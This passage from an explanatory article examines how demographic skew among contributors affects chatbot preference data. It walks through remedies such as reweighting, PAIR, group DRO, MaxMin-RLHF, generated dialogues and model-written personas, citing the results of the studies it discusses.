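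Meta's targets were also fairly modest. It wanted to match each country's existing generative AI users on age, gender and education. In the American subset, 18% are 55 or over, about half that age group's share of American adults. A developer who wants to serve people who don't use chatbots yet would have to recruit many more of them. Simpler software might help more than a higher quota, since the people who needed a video call to take part may well produce the dialogues that differ most from everyone else's.

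### Assigning topics and varying the replies

A developer can also assign topics to contributors instead of changing who contributes. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that OpenAssistant could have reduced the influence of its contributors' interests by using a random Wikipedia page to set the topic of a conversation, but they did not test the idea. It would address the part of input shift that comes from topics, and would probably lead to fewer questions about web servers. However, a random encyclopedia page is a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot, so drawing topics from a survey of the target population would make more sense. Assigned topics also leave contributors' habits and tastes unchanged, so a 26-year-old told to ask about hearing aids would still ask the question and judge the answer from a young person's point of view.

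In Community Alignment, contributors first compared replies to prepared prompts and then wrote their own prompts. The prepared prompts are less realistic, but they let many people judge the same replies. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can look for judgement shift separately from input shift.

Preference data can also have a gap when none of the candidate replies is the one a person wants. For example, some people who tell a chatbot about a bereavement would like a reply that draws on their faith. If all the candidate replies are secular, religious contributors cannot record that preference, however many of them the developer recruits.

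Zhang and colleagues had each of 21 language models write sets of four independent replies to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and family ties. When they asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They then trained Llama models on both kinds of reply to the PRISM prompts, with GPT-4o picking the replies closer to a given set of values. Training on independently written replies made the models little better at expressing those values. Models trained on the deliberately varied replies won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that the choice of replies limits what any group of raters can teach a model. But because GPT-4o both chose the training replies and scored the results, it doesn't show that real people would notice the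 difference.

### Weighting

Weighting makes some judgements count for more than others. Suppose a group supplies a share S of the data but makes up a share P of the target population. If each of its judgements counts w times, its weighted share of the data is wS divided by the sum of wS over all groups. Post-stratification sets w to P/S, so wS equals P for every group. Since the values of P add up to 1, each group's weighted share is also P.

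Suppose that men supply 89.1% of a project's judgements and women 10.9%, and that the target population is evenly split. (The figures come from OpenAssistant's survey, which can't establish them for the project as a whole.) The weights are

men: 0.5 / 0.891 = 0.56

women: 0.5 / 0.109 = 4.59

During training, the developer multiplies the loss for each judgement by its weight. In the invented example of the difficult manager, the advice to confront him wins about 56% of the unweighted comparisons but 40% of the weighted ones, the same share it would win with equal numbers of men and women. Weighting can therefore address judgement shift as far as one shared model can. It also helps with input shift when the questions that the smaller group asks more often are already in the data.

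The cost is a loss of precision, because half of the result now depends on about a tenth of the judgements. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 10,000 judgements, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 25,740. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 25,740, or about 3,880, which is 39% of the original. A confidence interval for a weighted average would be about 1.6 times as wide as for 10,000 equally weighted judgements.

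This is still better than discarding men's judgements until the numbers are equal, which would leave 2,180. A developer gains much more by recruiting from the smaller group. By the same formula, another 1,090 judgements from women would raise the effective sample size from about 3,880 to 7,010, after recalculating the weights. The same number from men would raise it to only about 3,930.

The formula treats the judgements as independent and equally variable. If three women supplied most of the 1,090 judgements, a weight of 4.59 would amplify their personal tastes. Survey researchers often cap large weights for this reason, accepting some remaining skew to get more stable results. Weighting by several characteristics at once makes large weights more likely, because some combinations, such as women over 65, may have few members in the data.

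Weighting also requires reliable population figures and truthful answers from contributors. Eckman and colleagues add that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for it are related to the judgements. Giving older volunteers more weight won't help if they judge replies as younger people do and other older people don't.

### Copying judgements with PAIR

Eckman and colleagues used these weights in a method called PAIR, which copies judgements from underrepresented groups instead of multiplying the loss on those judgements. They tested it on their simulated population, raising one half's chance of calling a tweet offensive and lowering the other half's, each by 5 to 30 percentage points.

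One of the researchers' skewed datasets had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive half and three from the more sensitive half. Dividing each half's 0.5 share by its share of the labels gives weights of 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75 and 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR uses each of the six labels once and each of the other three twice. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the tweets.

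For offensive language, the copies corrected most of the error the skew had caused. The classifier was about as good as one trained on representative labels at predicting what proportion of people would find a tweet offensive, even when the two halves disagreed strongly. The copies made little difference to its F1 score, which the skew had hardly affected.

The results for hate speech were mixed. On the full dataset, PAIR did no better than the skewed labels, and when the two halves differed moderately, the classifier trained on representative labels had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues think the likely reason is that hate speech was rare, since only 16.7% of the original labels marked a tweet as hate speech. When they repeated the experiment on the 360 tweets that divided people most evenly, PAIR and the representative labels both did better than the skewed ones.

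The simulation by Eckman and colleagues was close to a best case for weighting, because the skew was mild and all the systematic disagreement came from membership of one of two known groups. With a split of 89.1% men to 10.9% women, PAIR would use each woman's judgement about eight times, and a large model might memorise the repeated examples. PAIR was also tested with simulated types of annotator and yes-or-no classifiers, not with real age or gender groups or a model that writes replies. A developer could copy preference pairs in the same way, but it is unclear how well that would work.

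### Why weights can't fill a coverage gap

After weighting, the frequency of a behaviour a in a dataset is

Σ wᵢ · [a occurs in dialogue i] / Σ wᵢ

where the bracket is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If nobody in the data produced the behaviour, every bracket is 0 and so is the total, whatever the weights are. If a whole group is missing, S is 0 and the weight P/S doesn't even have a value.

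In the Edinburgh appointment recordings, older people used 389 actions, 264 of which never appeared in younger people's dialogues. A simulated user built by counting younger people's actions would never produce any of those 264, even if the researchers gave more weight to the younger people who most resembled older ones. Copying their dialogues has the same limit. A language model might still handle some of the missing behaviour because of its pretraining, but the weighting would not help.

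Weighting by age can also make a dataset look balanced when the few older people in it all have the factual style rather than the social one. Only new data can fill that gap, and a small quota may not supply enough. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of a group's dialogues, the chance that it never appears in n independent dialogues is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 dialogues and 5% for 300.

### Training for the worst-off group

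Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies a tenth of them has about a tenth of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces this average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups of (average loss on the group)

In the simplest version, each update calculates every group's average loss and adjusts the model to reduce the highest, so the group being targeted can change during training. The developer needs a group label for each training example, but not for the people who later use the model. OpenAssistant's released files don't record age or gender, so developers can't use them to train a model this way for either trait.

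In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on the celebrity photographs, where the smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO at first had the same worst-group accuracy. The network was large enough to fit every training image, so there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group, even though it did badly on new images of blond men.

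Group DRO worked once the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early. With early stopping, its accuracy on the worst group was 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training, though its average accuracy was lower (91.8% compared with 94.6%). On a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 77.7% and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Perfect fitting is a problem for weighting too, because a loss of zero multiplied by a weight of 4.59 is still zero.

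These tasks had agreed right answers, so the results are evidence about differences in inputs, not in judgement. The drop in average accuracy was small, but its size depends on the mix of groups in the target population. Suppose a method raises the error rate for younger people from 10% to 13% and lowers it for older people from 20% to 17%. The average error stays at 15% if the two groups are the same size, but rises from 11% to 13.4% if 90% of users are younger. Group DRO can also give heavy weight to a group whose questions are harder, even though more training may achieve little there.

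### Worst-group training without labels

In 2018, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a version that doesn't need group labels. It gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly, whoever they come from. The developer chooses the share α of the smallest group to protect, and training guards against every reweighting of the data up to a size of

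(1/α − 1)²

Hashimoto and colleagues train a model to minimise its loss under the worst reweighting of the data, with a limit on how far the reweighting can depart from the original. The limit depends on the smallest group to be protected, and is 1 for a group that makes up half the data and 81 for a group that makes up a tenth. They prove that no group of at least that size can have a higher average loss than the worst of these reweightings. When the group is small, guarding against so many reweightings can make training very cautious.

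"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" examines products that learn from their own users. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and people left at a rate equal to the model's error. Chance differences grew with each round of retraining, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained. The paper's method, distributionally robust optimization, prevented this decline in examples where ordinary training failed, and it raised satisfaction among minority users in a test of text autocompletion. According to the paper, however, no algorithm can protect a group that has almost disappeared from the data.

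For age and gender, the method may give extra weight to the wrong examples, because a high loss can come from a careless rating or one person's odd taste as well as from an older person's unusual question. Its guarantee is most useful when losses differ much more between groups than within them. That condition doesn't fit the evidence that age and gender explain little of how individuals judge replies.

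### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply worst-group training to judgement shift. They learn a separate reward model for each group and then train the conversational model to

maximise the minimum over groups of (average reward from the group's reward model) − β × (distance from the starting model)

For each update, the method scores the model's current replies with every reward model, picks the group with the lowest average score, and takes a PPO step towards what that group prefers.

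These averages may not be comparable. The usual loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies, so adding 10 to every score from one group's model leaves the loss unchanged but could change which group counts as the worst off. A developer would need to put the scores on a common scale first, perhaps by measuring how much each group gains over the starting model.

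MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need demographic labels, as long as the data shows which judgements came from the same person. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The people in each resulting group have similar preferences, but the groups may have little to do with age or gender.

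In the larger of their two experiments, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model trained on both groups in equal numbers predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42%, worse than guessing, because the model applied the majority's preferences to everyone.

The table shows how often replies from the trained models beat those of the starting model, for three pairs of simulated groups.

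| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with the 10-to-1 data, MaxMin-RLHF improved results for the smaller group by 10 to 15 points without worsening results for the larger one. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of people in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where its advantage is 1 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Men's and women's preferences also overlap much more than those of groups that a researcher has defined by their tastes.

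*MPO* (2025) says that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of compute and that its training is unstable, because it needs several reward models and has to balance conflicting goals. This criticism seems plausible, although it also supports the paper's case for its own competing method.

### Generated and borrowed dialogues

If a group has supplied only a few dialogues, a language model can write more in the same style. Qi and Inaba tried this in *Data Augmentation Integrating Dialogue Flow and Style to Adapt Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2024), using Japanese conversations between a travel agent and a customer planning a trip. Customers aged 7 to 17 were often vague about what they wanted, so the agent had to ask and confirm more. The task was to predict the agent's next move, such as asking about the season or confirming a request.

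To imitate a shortage of data, the researchers kept only 18 training dialogues, from three young customers. GPT-4 compared a few of these with dialogues from older customers and described how the young customers and their agents talked. A second model, fine-tuned first on all customers' dialogues and then on only the young customers' dialogues, generated new sequences of agent moves. GPT-3.5 then wrote dialogues that followed these sequences and matched the style GPT-4 had described.

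The researchers repeated the experiment with four different sets of three young customers. The table gives the average scores for one of the two prediction models they trained. The exact match rate counts only predictions that contain all the right moves for the agent's next turn and no others. The partial match rate also gives credit when only some of the moves are right.

| Training dialogues | Exact match | Partial match |
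|---|---|---|
| 18 from 3 young customers | 23.5% | 34.4% |
| 210 from adults | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 30.1% | 42.0% |
| Both, plus generated dialogues | 30.8% | 42.8% |
| 210 from adults, 60 from 10 young customers | 31.2% | 44.3% |

Generated dialogues improved both measures by less than one percentage point. With the other prediction model, the gain was about 0.3 points. Real dialogues from seven more young customers helped more, especially on partial matches. Qi and Inaba suggest that the gains were small because the generated dialogues lacked the fillers of real speech and nobody had filtered out the bad ones. The first two rows also show the risk of training only on the group of interest, since a model trained on 210 dialogues with adults performed better on young customers than one trained on 18 dialogues with young customers.

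Unlike weighting, generation can add behaviour missing from the data, so it could help with coverage gaps as well as input shift. In one of the four trials, the method produced 10,412 new combinations of a move and the moves before it, and 956 of them (about 9%) occurred in real dialogues with 17 other young customers. The rest may be realistic combinations that these customers happened not to produce, or mistakes, and a developer can't tell which without collecting more real dialogues.

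Another option is to reuse data from earlier speakers who resemble the new user. *Knowledge transfer between speakers for personalised dialogue management* (Casanueva, Hain and colleagues, 2015) presents a voice-controlled home system for people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to understand. The method measures how similar each earlier speaker is to the new user and gives data from similar speakers more influence over the dialogue policy. The researchers tested it only on simulated users. A system for a talkative older person could likewise learn mostly from other talkative people, whatever their age. This addresses input shift without demographic labels, but it can't help if nobody similar has contributed data.

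### Do model-written personas resemble the groups they imitate?

Some developers go further and have a language model play people from the missing group. This could address judgement shift too, but only if the persona supplies preferences as well as questions, and those preferences match those of real members of the group. In the follow-up to PRISM, GPT-4o did poorly at guessing individuals' favourite models. Predicting the spread of opinion in a whole group may be easier.

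Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested this on survey questions from 131 countries. For each question, they divided a country's population by age and gender and, where relevant, by education, religion or ethnicity. A language model wrote a persona for each group and several perspectives its members might hold. A second model predicted how someone with each perspective would answer.

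They compared the predictions with real survey answers for 79% of the groups, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answer shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The average distance was 0.27 with several perspectives per group and 0.38 with only one. A single persona therefore makes a group look more uniform than it is, which is a good reason not to use one typical persona to represent all 70-year-olds in a dataset.

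A distance of 0.27 still leaves considerable error. For whole countries the distance was 0.21, so some of the errors for individual groups cancelled out in the average. Wu and colleagues report no comparison with giving every group its country's average answers, so it is hard to know how much the personas captured about age or gender. They also warn that the personas may repeat stereotypes. Using a larger model to write the personas made the predictions slightly worse.

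In the same study, counting every group equally gave slightly more accurate predictions for a country than weighting the groups by population, apparently because the predictions were less accurate for the larger groups. Population weights are correct when the data for each group is sound, but they can make the result worse when a heavily weighted group has bad data. Wu and colleagues studied survey answers, not ratings of chatbot replies, and didn't train a model on the personas. Personas seem more useful for finding questions that a dataset has missed than for deciding which answers older people would prefer.

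### Adapting replies to the user

Most of these methods produce one model that treats everyone alike. A developer can instead give the model information about the user, so that it learns which replies suit which kinds of people. This addresses judgement shift more fully than balancing can, because no single reply about the difficult manager suits both most men and most women.

Conditioning on the user also prevents the larger group's judgements from determining the replies that the smaller group gets, but it doesn't add any data. In the project with 10,000 judgements, the replies for women would depend on women's 1,090 judgements and whatever the model could learn from men's. If the training data contains no older people and the model is told that a user is 75, its replies will depend on pretraining, and perhaps on stereotypes. In the follow-up to PRISM, participants gave lower ratings to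 a model that received a description of them.

A reply that changes with the user's age isn't necessarily a better one. In their survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani separate three goals that need different tests:

- A model can follow a perspective that the user has stated. If someone says they can't risk losing their job, it should advise caution about confronting the manager.
- It can cover the range of views that people hold, by explaining both approaches in one reply.
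- It can match how common each view is in a population, which is useful for predicting a survey but not for advising one person.

A reply that covers both approaches doesn't require guessing the user's age or gender, but it is longer, and some people would rather have a single recommendation. Writing such a reply also depends on knowing which views people hold. Among 70 works available by October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found none that met their criteria and tested whether a model covers the range of views within a demographic group, such as older women.
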